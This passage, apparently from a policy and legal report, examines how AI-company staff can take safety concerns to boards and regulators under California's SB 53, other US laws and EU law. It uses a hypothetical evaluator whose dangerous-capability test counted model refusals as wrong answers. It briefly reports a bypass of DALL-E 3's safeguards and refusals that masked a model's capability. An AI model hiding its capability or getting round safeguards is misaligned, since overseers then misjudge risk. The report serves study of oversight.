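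The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), doubts that the trust would prevail in a serious conflict. He reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which seems to him to be a general good-governance body with no special focus on AI safety. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how easily shareholders could dissolve the trust.

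GovAI suggested a simpler measure that Anthropic could have adopted, which was to require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. This would give the directors a chance to ask about objections while the launch could still be delayed.

### What California makes companies show their directors

SB 53 requires large developers to share the reports they receive through their anonymous internal process, and their responses, with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI counts this among the law's most important features, because the board learns what employees are worried about and can check on the process itself.

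Under this rule, Compliance can close a report but can't keep it from the board. People usually call what the directors receive a summary, but the statute refers to sharing "the disclosures and responses", so a slide showing only that the company received six reports and closed six would arguably not comply. The Act doesn't specify who compiles the material or how much detail it must contain, so a company could probably condense a long complaint to a paragraph and lose the detail about refusals.

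If an employee's report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company has no duty to share it with that person. This exception doesn't forbid the company to share the report anyway, and it doesn't cover managers below the rank of officer or an executive's close colleagues. The evaluator's complaint accuses nobody of wrongdoing, so the chief executive would receive it along with everyone else. She could trigger the exception by accusing him, but doing so without evidence of wrongdoing would weaken an otherwise careful report.

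A bigger gap is that the directors only have to be told about reports made through the anonymous process. If the evaluator argues about the score in a team meeting and loses, nobody has to tell them. OpenAI prefers to settle safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, and the more it settles that way, the fewer its directors see.

Quarterly reporting is too slow for a concern about a launch ten days away. It's better for noticing patterns, such as four complaints about rushed tests in a year, all closed without action. Directors who have seen such a pattern in writing will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about it.

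The leading AI developers are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts expect directors to try to learn about the business's most serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The complaint alleged that managers had received test results showing contamination, but that the board had no system for monitoring food safety and never discussed the results. Directors of an AI company might face a similar claim after a disaster if alarming test results had stayed with management.

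### Three approaches to a board

Two of OpenAI's most senior executives supplied the evidence its board acted on when it removed Altman in November 2023. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, was both chief scientist and a director, so he had much better access to the board than an ordinary employee. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had written a 52-page document about Altman at the request of independent directors and had sent it to three of them, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send the document to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

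The document accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of it concerned management, but Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, describes one item about risk assessment in her book *The Optimist* (2025). Altman had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that according to the legal department, the GPT-4 Turbo model didn't need to go before a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that.

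The directors fired Altman on 17 November and announced that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). Sutskever also lost his board seat, and he left OpenAI in May 2024. Murati, who had been interim chief executive for a few days, left that September. Both founded AI companies, which few people who raise concerns about their boss will be able to do.

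The executives' message reached the board without being blocked or edited, but it wasn't adequately checked. Sutskever testified that the screenshots in his document came mostly from Murati and that he hadn't verified some of her claims with the people they concerned. He also said that the directors were inexperienced and rushed the process. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

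The review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Toner told a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors therefore couldn't tell how well those processes worked. The two accounts can be reconciled, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them have a safety problem whether or not any particular model is dangerous. In response to the review, OpenAI's new board set up an anonymous reporting line, among other measures.

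In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner described taking a security concern to OpenAI directors uninvited. He had no board seat and was a researcher on the company's team working on the control of future AI systems. He said he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and key technical secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly told him it was helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors.

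Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI directors about security seems to have worked, since he heard that they then pressed management on the issue. But human resources also formally warned him for going to the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking, and he says the company told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

OpenAI told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, particularly of the incident, which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared a document with three outside researchers. He says it contained ideas about safety and security, that he had removed anything sensitive, and that asking outsiders for such feedback was normal at OpenAI. The two sides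 agree on much of what he did but disagree about the motive for the penalty. An employer can punish a genuine breach more harshly because of an earlier complaint. Mowshowitz calls Aschenbrenner's version credible when writing about OpenAI's later dismissal of three safety researchers, who addressed a letter to its directors after losing their jobs. The written warning would be the best evidence either way, since it would show whether OpenAI objected to the memo's contents or to its going to the board.

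Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tried several other ways to raise a concern before he wrote to the company's board. In December 2023 he found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. He said Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, which didn't reply. He then posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, and took it down after Microsoft's legal department told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state.

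Jones wrote to Microsoft's board on 6 March 2024 and made the letter public, along with another to the Federal Trade Commission. He wrote that the image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures even from harmless prompts, and that Microsoft had refused his requests to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. He made a specific request to a committee that could act on it, asking the board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee to look into decisions by management and the legal department and to start an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents.

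No reply from the directors became public. A spokesperson said that Microsoft had robust internal channels for such concerns. Within days CNBC found that the tool was refusing several of the prompts Jones had complained about, but the press had already reported the story, so the change is hard to attribute to the board. Jones was still working at Microsoft when he published the letter.

### Giving directors their own source of information

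Aschenbrenner and Jones had to decide for themselves which directors to approach and what to send. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has proposed an arrangement that would depend less on individual courage. He argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, a paper first circulated in 2023, that AI companies should set up a team that checks how well they manage risk and reports to the board. Banks and many other large companies have had such teams for decades.

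In the model that internal auditors generally use, the staff who build and test a product manage its risks from day to day, and risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors then check whether these arrangements work. They answer to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the chief executive. According to Schuett, internal auditors at an AI company could find weak practices, give the directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

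An auditor would help the evaluator even if she never complained. A routine check of the biology test might include comparing a sample of transcripts with their scores, which would reveal refusals marked as wrong answers. If she did complain, her complaint would go to someone who reports to a committee of directors. A third party already reviews Anthropic every year, but that review covers whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, so it could easily miss a flawed scoring script.

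Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the arrangement depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. The last problem seems the hardest, because few people can tell that a model is underperforming on a biology test, and the company probably wants them on the testing team.

A second design already exists in American accounting law, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, had warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the company's accounts. Lay gave her warning to a law firm that had worked on some of the transactions she questioned, and the firm advised that no wider investigation was necessary.

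The Act requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential, anonymous way for employees to submit them. Only independent directors may sit on the committee. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them.

Companies often let an outside vendor or their own staff receive complaints and pass on those that meet set criteria, so the committee doesn't have to open every message itself. If a safety committee had the same duty, the change for the evaluator would be that the directors wrote the criteria. They could tell Compliance which complaints it may close and which it must forward. They could also insist on seeing, within a day, any complaint about an imminent launch. More complaints would then reach them, and some would waste their time.

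Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so it must now have a procedure for accounting complaints that independent directors control, as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have had to for years. An accountant at any of these companies can use it to report a contract she thinks was recorded in the wrong quarter. An evaluator who thinks a weapons test missed something isn't guaranteed a procedure that independent directors control. If SB 53 applies to her employer, she can use the process it requires, but the quarterly reports from that process go to officers who may have approved the launch.

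### What a director needs in order to act

Suppose the evaluator writes to a member of the safety committee nine days before launch. She tells him that the script counted refusals as wrong answers, that she had one attempt per question, and that the Safety Advisory Group may not know either fact.

A director first needs to be independent enough to risk displeasing the chief executive. It helps to have no job at the company and no financial stake in the launch date. But OpenAI's independent directors held no equity in the company in 2023, and most of them still lost their seats after the board dismissed Sam Altman and staff and investors sided with him. Asking for one test to be rerun is a much smaller step, and a director can take it without risking the whole board's seats.

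A director also needs technical advice from someone management didn't choose. If he asks the company for an expert, he may get one of the two biologists who were unimpressed by the model. He can still check some things without an expert. Say the test had 100 questions, the company's warning level was 65 correct answers, and the model scored 62 with ten refusals. The manager thinks the model would have failed most of those ten. Even if the manager is right, the model could have reached 65 by answering just three of them correctly. The director can work that out with simple arithmetic, provided someone has told him about the refusals.

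Nine days is probably enough time to repeat the test, but not if the committee next meets in three weeks. A single director generally can't order anything, so he has to persuade the chair to call a meeting or persuade an executive to rerun the test voluntarily. At OpenAI, the committee's power to delay a release makes a voluntary rerun more likely.

Finally, he needs to talk to the evaluator. Her four lines leave out which version of the model she tested and where the transcripts are, and a quarterly summary would include even less. If she wrote anonymously and Compliance allows it, he can send her questions through the reporting line. He should then hear from the manager too, a step OpenAI's directors skipped with Altman.

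The director could expose her when he talks to the manager, because only four people saw the result and only one of them has complained about the script. Delaware law lets a director examine company records for purposes related to his role, so he could ask for the transcripts behind every score that came close to a threshold that year. Those transcripts would cover several tests, including the biology test, and he could raise the refusals as something he had noticed himself.

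## Protection under United States law

If the evaluator's manager works out that she complained and fires her, she needs a statute that forbids firing her for that kind of report, because an at-will employee may be unable to enforce the company's own promise not to retaliate. Congress has not passed such a statute specifically for AI safety. California has two laws that could help her, a whistleblower law that covers every industry and the AI provisions of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

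### California's general rule

California Labor Code section 1102.5 forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting a suspected violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation. She can report it to a government agency, to her manager or someone else with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

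The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", according to the full text reproduced by Shouse Law Group, a law firm. Without those words, a company could argue that an evaluator who reports a bad test isn't protected because she is only doing her job. The section also covers people whom the employer only suspects of reporting. If the company wrongly blamed one of the two biologists for the complaint and dismissed him, he could sue, provided he was an employee. An employer also may not retaliate against a whistleblower's relatives, which matters because couples in the industry often both work on AI.

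Under one exception, the section doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. If she copied the transcripts to her own laptop, the company could say it dismissed her for that.

In court, the employee must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth, notes that the California Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint company, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this through the company's anonymous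 ethics line. The company said it had dismissed him for poor performance, and the court held that he didn't have to prove this reason false.

The rule helps most when an employer may have had two motives, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI. But he would first have needed to show that his security memo reported a violation of law, and weak security at an AI company probably wasn't illegal in itself in 2023. Similarly, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help staff who feared catastrophic harm from AI, because those risks weren't yet illegal.

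### How a company's framework becomes law

SB 53 changed this partly by creating new legal duties. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids materially false statements about those frameworks or about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports a developer's breach of its framework is therefore reporting a violation of law and can rely on section 1102.5.

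This indirect effect extends beyond the safety team. A security engineer or lawyer who reports that the company skipped a required test has the same protection as an evaluator, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right of staff outside risk assessment to report violations. LawAI notes that employees can for the first time correct their company's public statements about its framework, but only by telling the authorities or people inside the company.

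The duty to follow a framework applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A start-up with a model of that size but less revenue has no such duty. Under the Act, its staff can still report false statements about catastrophic risk, but they cannot report a breach of a safety policy that the company published voluntarily on the basis of the breach alone.

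Large developers also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If a company deletes a specific promise from its framework, the attorney general can no longer enforce it and staff can no longer report its breach as illegal. The company is free to make a material change as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

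### Reporting a danger when nobody has broken the law

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that involves no violation. It added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code for "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some thefts of a model's files.

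The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, since assessing such risks is her job. It is less clear who else does, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risk.

Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

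- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the billion dollars. The definition also excludes harm from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The manager could use this exclusion against the evaluator by arguing that the model's best answers are in textbooks.

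| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1, added by SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees |
| What they can report | A violation of any state or federal statute, or of a regulation | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The attorney general or a federal authority |
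| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the reporter, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem | The same, but the employee who can investigate must also be a covered employee |
| People the employer wrongly suspects, and relatives | Included | Not mentioned |
| Exception for trade secrets | Yes | No |

Neither section mentions journalists. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list may also not cover the evaluator's letter to a director on the safety committee. The board as a whole has authority over her, but a company could argue that a single director does not. She could avoid this argument by sending the same letter to her manager.

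### The anonymous process

Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response.

A monthly update could come too late for a launch in ten days, but the evaluator would learn from it if the company had stopped looking into her report. She could then take her report to the attorney general. LawAI sees this as one of the main benefits of the updates. It also points out that the Act doesn't define "reasonable", so a company might let its own lawyers run the process.

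The Act guarantees access only to covered employees. If a company interprets that term narrowly and excludes everyone else, each report also becomes easier to trace. The Act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the writer.

### The evaluator's four complaints under the Act

The evaluator's protection depends heavily on how she describes the flawed biology test.

Suppose she reports that the company broke its own policy by testing a version of the model that refused a tenth of the questions. If the company's published framework under SB 53 forbids this, both sections protect her. If the rule appears only in a voluntary document, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, her case is weaker. But she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the rule binds the company, and a court could find that she had it even if the court concludes that the rule isn't binding.

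An employee who thinks the company's policy is too weak has no violation to report, so she has to show a danger. A general complaint that the company has set its threshold too high probably doesn't qualify, because it doesn't identify a specific danger. She would have something specific to report if a transcript showed a model that is about to launch solving a problem in making a pathogen, and a biologist confirmed that the solution is hard to find elsewhere.

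Her actual complaint, that the test was poor, is the hardest case. The refusals show only that the company doesn't know whether the model reaches the warning level. To show a danger, she also has to argue that the model would have answered at least three of the refused questions correctly, that its answers amount to expert-level assistance, and that someone could use them to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Her best evidence may be the warning level itself, which the company chose as a sign that a model might help a novice make a weapon. The company can't easily call her concern fanciful when a plausible correction for the refusals puts the model past that level. Still, a judge could reject her claim at any of these steps.

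Her position is strongest if the company publishes a launch document claiming that it tested the model at full strength. That claim would be a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the transcripts contradict it. SB 53 excuses false statements if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The manager might say he sincerely believed that the refusals made no difference, but that belief is about the model's ability, and it would do less to justify a false description of the test.

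Ten days before launch, the company hasn't published anything, so it may not have violated the law yet. But section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would result in a violation, so she can refuse if her manager asks her to write or approve the false sentence.

### When sincerity is not enough

Suppose instead that she never saw the transcripts. A colleague told her over lunch that the model had seemed evasive, and she remembers an earlier version doing better on similar questions. She sincerely believes the new model is dangerous and the low score is a mistake.

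An employee whose concern rests on a lunchtime remark and her memory of an older model can use the anonymous process, because it requires only good faith. If her manager recognises her from the details and demotes her, she may have no claim under the Act, even though she used the process correctly. Section 1107.1 bans retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief, and the remark and the memory are probably not enough.

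The different standards for reporting a concern and for legal protection make some sense. A company can check an employee's hunch cheaply, while a lawsuit is expensive for both sides and should perhaps require more. But an employee who reads that she may report in good faith could easily assume that good faith is also enough for the law to protect her. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, and a good notice would explain the difference. Asking to see the transcripts before she wrote anything would also help her.

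### What she could win

Commentators disagree about the maximum fine a developer can face for retaliation. LawAI puts it at $10,000, while others cite the $1 million maximum that SB 53 sets for violations. The text of the Act rules out the higher figure, because the $1 million penalty applies only to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Section 1107.1, which bans retaliation, is in a different code and sets no fixed penalty.

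The $10,000 figure comes from section 1102.5, which allows a civil penalty of up to that amount "for each violation of this section" and awards it to the employee. SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in force and makes the remedies cumulative, so the evaluator could receive up to $10,000 if the company punished her for reporting a violation of law. If she had reported only a danger, the wording suggests that even this penalty would not apply. A developer that promised in its published framework not to retaliate could still face the $1 million penalty if it broke that promise, since doing so would arguably violate the framework.

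A company that earns $500 million a year takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so a penalty of that size is unlikely to deter it, but a lawsuit might. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, explains that an employer who violates section 1102.5 may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. The court can also award damages and lawyers' fees. For a researcher whose pay includes shares in a fast-growing AI company, the lost shares could be worth far more than the penalty.

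SB 53 also lets her ask for an injunction while the case continues. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The injunction could put her back in her job within weeks, but it wouldn't delay the launch.

An employee can also complain to California's Labor Commissioner, usually within a year of the retaliation. In June 2026, the office's list of the statutes it enforces, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, included section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1. The omission may be an oversight, because section 1107.1 refers to administrative proceedings as well as lawsuits, but someone who had reported only a danger would be wise to ask a lawyer about going to court.

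### Contractors, cyberattacks and the 50-person threshold

Both sections protect only employees. An earlier version of SB 53 included contractors, but legislators removed them, among other changes, to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly committee. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous abilities. If the two biologists work under contract and come to agree with the evaluator, they can't safely say so. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that he is really an employee.

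The legislature narrowed the bill in other ways during 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the March version protected every employee who reported a critical risk, not just those who work on safety, and covered cyberattacks in general. The final Act covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An employee can therefore rely on section 1107.1 if they fear that a model will shut down a power grid unprompted, but not if they fear that criminals will use the model to do it, however many people might die. This gap looks more serious now than it may have in 2025, because OpenAI has said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cyberattack.

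The threshold for harm fell during the same months, from more than 100 people to more than 50. LawAI still considers the threshold too high and too hard to judge. It calls the 50-person requirement unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths might not meet the threshold if the deaths occurred in separate incidents.

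The Act sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. If the evaluator believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people, the possible harm is far above the threshold, but the expected harm is ten deaths. She has to guess whether a judge would call that risk "material" and the danger "substantial". A cautious employee might stay silent, and her silence would do the most harm in the case of the unlikely disasters that the Act is meant to prevent.

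It is also unclear what the authorities would do with an employee's report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is dangerous but has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. LawAI also criticises the outside channels for lacking confidentiality. That seems too harsh on the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 opens to covered employees. According to the Senate committee's summary of existing law, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

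The narrow scope has a reasonable defence. People whose job is to assess catastrophic risk are more likely than a salesperson to know whether a worrying transcript matters, so their reports should be better informed. The attorney general's office probably has few people who can judge a biology test, and it could miss a good report among many weak ones.

The limits on recipients also keep dangerous information, such as the evaluator's transcripts, away from people who don't need it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider security and trade secrets before passing the reports to other parts of government. The need to protect this information is a good reason to exclude the press and to leave the transcripts out of a first report, but not to exclude contractors, because those who test a model have already seen what it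 can produce.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. A low figure could mean that companies are resolving concerns themselves or that staff are afraid to report them.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

An evaluator in New York may have better protection than one in California. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. She would still need a reasonable belief in the danger, but she wouldn't need to show that it threatened more than 50 people.

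New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as requiring safety disclosures and incident reports, and Illinois' SB 315 as the first law to require annual independent audits, from 2028. The article mentions whistleblower protection only for California, but its comparison is brief, and the other two laws may also contain some. Both states also have a general whistleblower law. Since January 2025, Illinois' amended Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The evaluator whose only evidence is a lunchtime remark might have a claim in Illinois that she would not have in California.

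The new laws should also have the same indirect effect as SB 53. If a developer fails to report an incident as the RAISE Act requires, an employee who reveals the failure is reporting a violation of state law, and New York's general statute protects such reports.

Utah came close to passing a law that dealt with whistleblowers directly. State representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have given them a right to sue. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring the legislation back.

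### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, would give staff across the country a single set of rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with a bipartisan group of co-sponsors on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in favour of the bill.

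The bill has not become law. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that a single objection can stop, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the Senate and House don't both pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

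The bill would fill several gaps in California's law. According to Legal 500, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. The evaluator would still have to connect a flawed test to a danger, but she could argue that a company that refused to rerun the test had failed to respond appropriately. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill also covers security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology. That provision would have fit Aschenbrenner's memo well. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the proposals before passing them.

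Federal law currently helps mainly when a safety problem also involves some other kind of wrongdoing. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects its staff if they report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Act might protect an evaluator there who reported believing that a launch document had misled investors about a model's safety, but it would not protect one who reported a poor test that nobody had misrepresented.

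### Whether Washington could override California

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, SB 53, but so far no federal statute does. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then proposed a framework for legislation, and the Federal Trade Commission drafted a policy statement on pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes that none of these is a statute. SB 53 therefore remains in force, though a court could still rule against it.

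The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective.

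If Congress passed the original version of the FRONTIER Act, it could override the state duties that make it illegal for a developer to break its framework. The state ban on retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger might survive, since it regulates how a company treats its staff rather than what it publishes. Section 1102.5 would very probably survive, because the bill preserves state laws of general application. That section already covers violations of federal statutes, and the Act would require developers to write plans for managing severe risks and to report incidents. A Californian employee dismissed for revealing a breach of those federal duties could therefore still sue.

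## Protection under European and British law

If the evaluator did the same job in her company's Dublin office, she would depend on European law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires each member state to pass a law protecting people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection and data privacy. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and has its own, older law.

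### What the Directive gives her

The Directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, suppliers' staff, former employees and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. If the two biologists who tried the model were contractors, they could safely speak up in Dublin but not in California.

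She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions and breaches that are "very likely to occur", so she can report before the launch.

If the company then demotes her, she has to show only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court presumes the demotion was retaliation, and the company must prove it had good grounds. In California she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the demotion. The Directive also lets her disclose trade secrets if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach, though it doesn't excuse any crime she committed to obtain them. No employment contract can remove these rights.

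Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, keep the reporter's identity confidential and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and a further three months to give feedback. An evaluator who reports a concern ten days before a launch might therefore not get feedback until almost three months after the launch.

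The Directive requires governments to encourage internal reporting, but she can go straight to a public authority. The authority has the same seven days to acknowledge her report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

The Directive also protects some people who go public, which neither of California's two sections mentions. A person is protected if they have reported to an authority, with or without telling their employer first, and no appropriate action followed within the time limit. They can go public without waiting if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. They can also do so if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve little.

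The exception for irreversible damage would help her most if the company planned to let anyone download the model, because the company could never recall the copies. If customers could reach the model only through the company's servers, the company could withdraw it after launch, so her case for going straight to a newspaper would be weaker.

An evaluator's rights in practice depend on national law. Koivula, of the Future of Life Institute, and Koch, of AIWI, write in a guide to the EU Whistleblower Directive that every member state had adopted a law implementing it by July 2025. However, the European Commission found in a 2024 review that several of these laws needed improvement, including in their protection against retaliation. Countries have also implemented the rules on public disclosure differently, often treating it as a last resort, so an evaluator in Ireland, for example, should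 check Irish law before talking to a journalist.

### A weak test under the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. The article is a single sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*.

How much this helps the evaluator depends on what the AI Act requires of a test. California mainly requires a developer to follow its own framework. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. If specialists agree that testers should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse and sample many answers, a test with one attempt per question may breach the Act even if the company's policy allows it. Her complaint about a poor test,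 the hardest one to protect in California, is therefore easier to present as a violation in Europe.

The Directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that is formally lawful but defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. If a company completed every required step of an evaluation but tested a version of the model that refused the most dangerous questions, a lawyer could argue that this defeated the purpose of requiring the evaluation. A court would have to decide how far that argument extends, but it gives the evaluator a reply when the company says it completed every step.

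The Directive still doesn't cover some complaints. The EU's code of practice lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so an employee who writes that her company has complied with the law but should choose a stricter threshold has not reported a breach. Ordinary employment law may help her, since most European countries require employers to have a valid reason for dismissing someone. In Ireland, that protection generally starts after a year's service. Employment law still protects her less than whistleblower law would, and it does little if her manager stops promoting her rather than dismissing her.

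Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Article 2(8) of the Act, in the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An evaluator who reports a bad test shortly before a European launch can point to the breach the launch will cause, but one who is worried about a model the company never intends to sell has a harder case.

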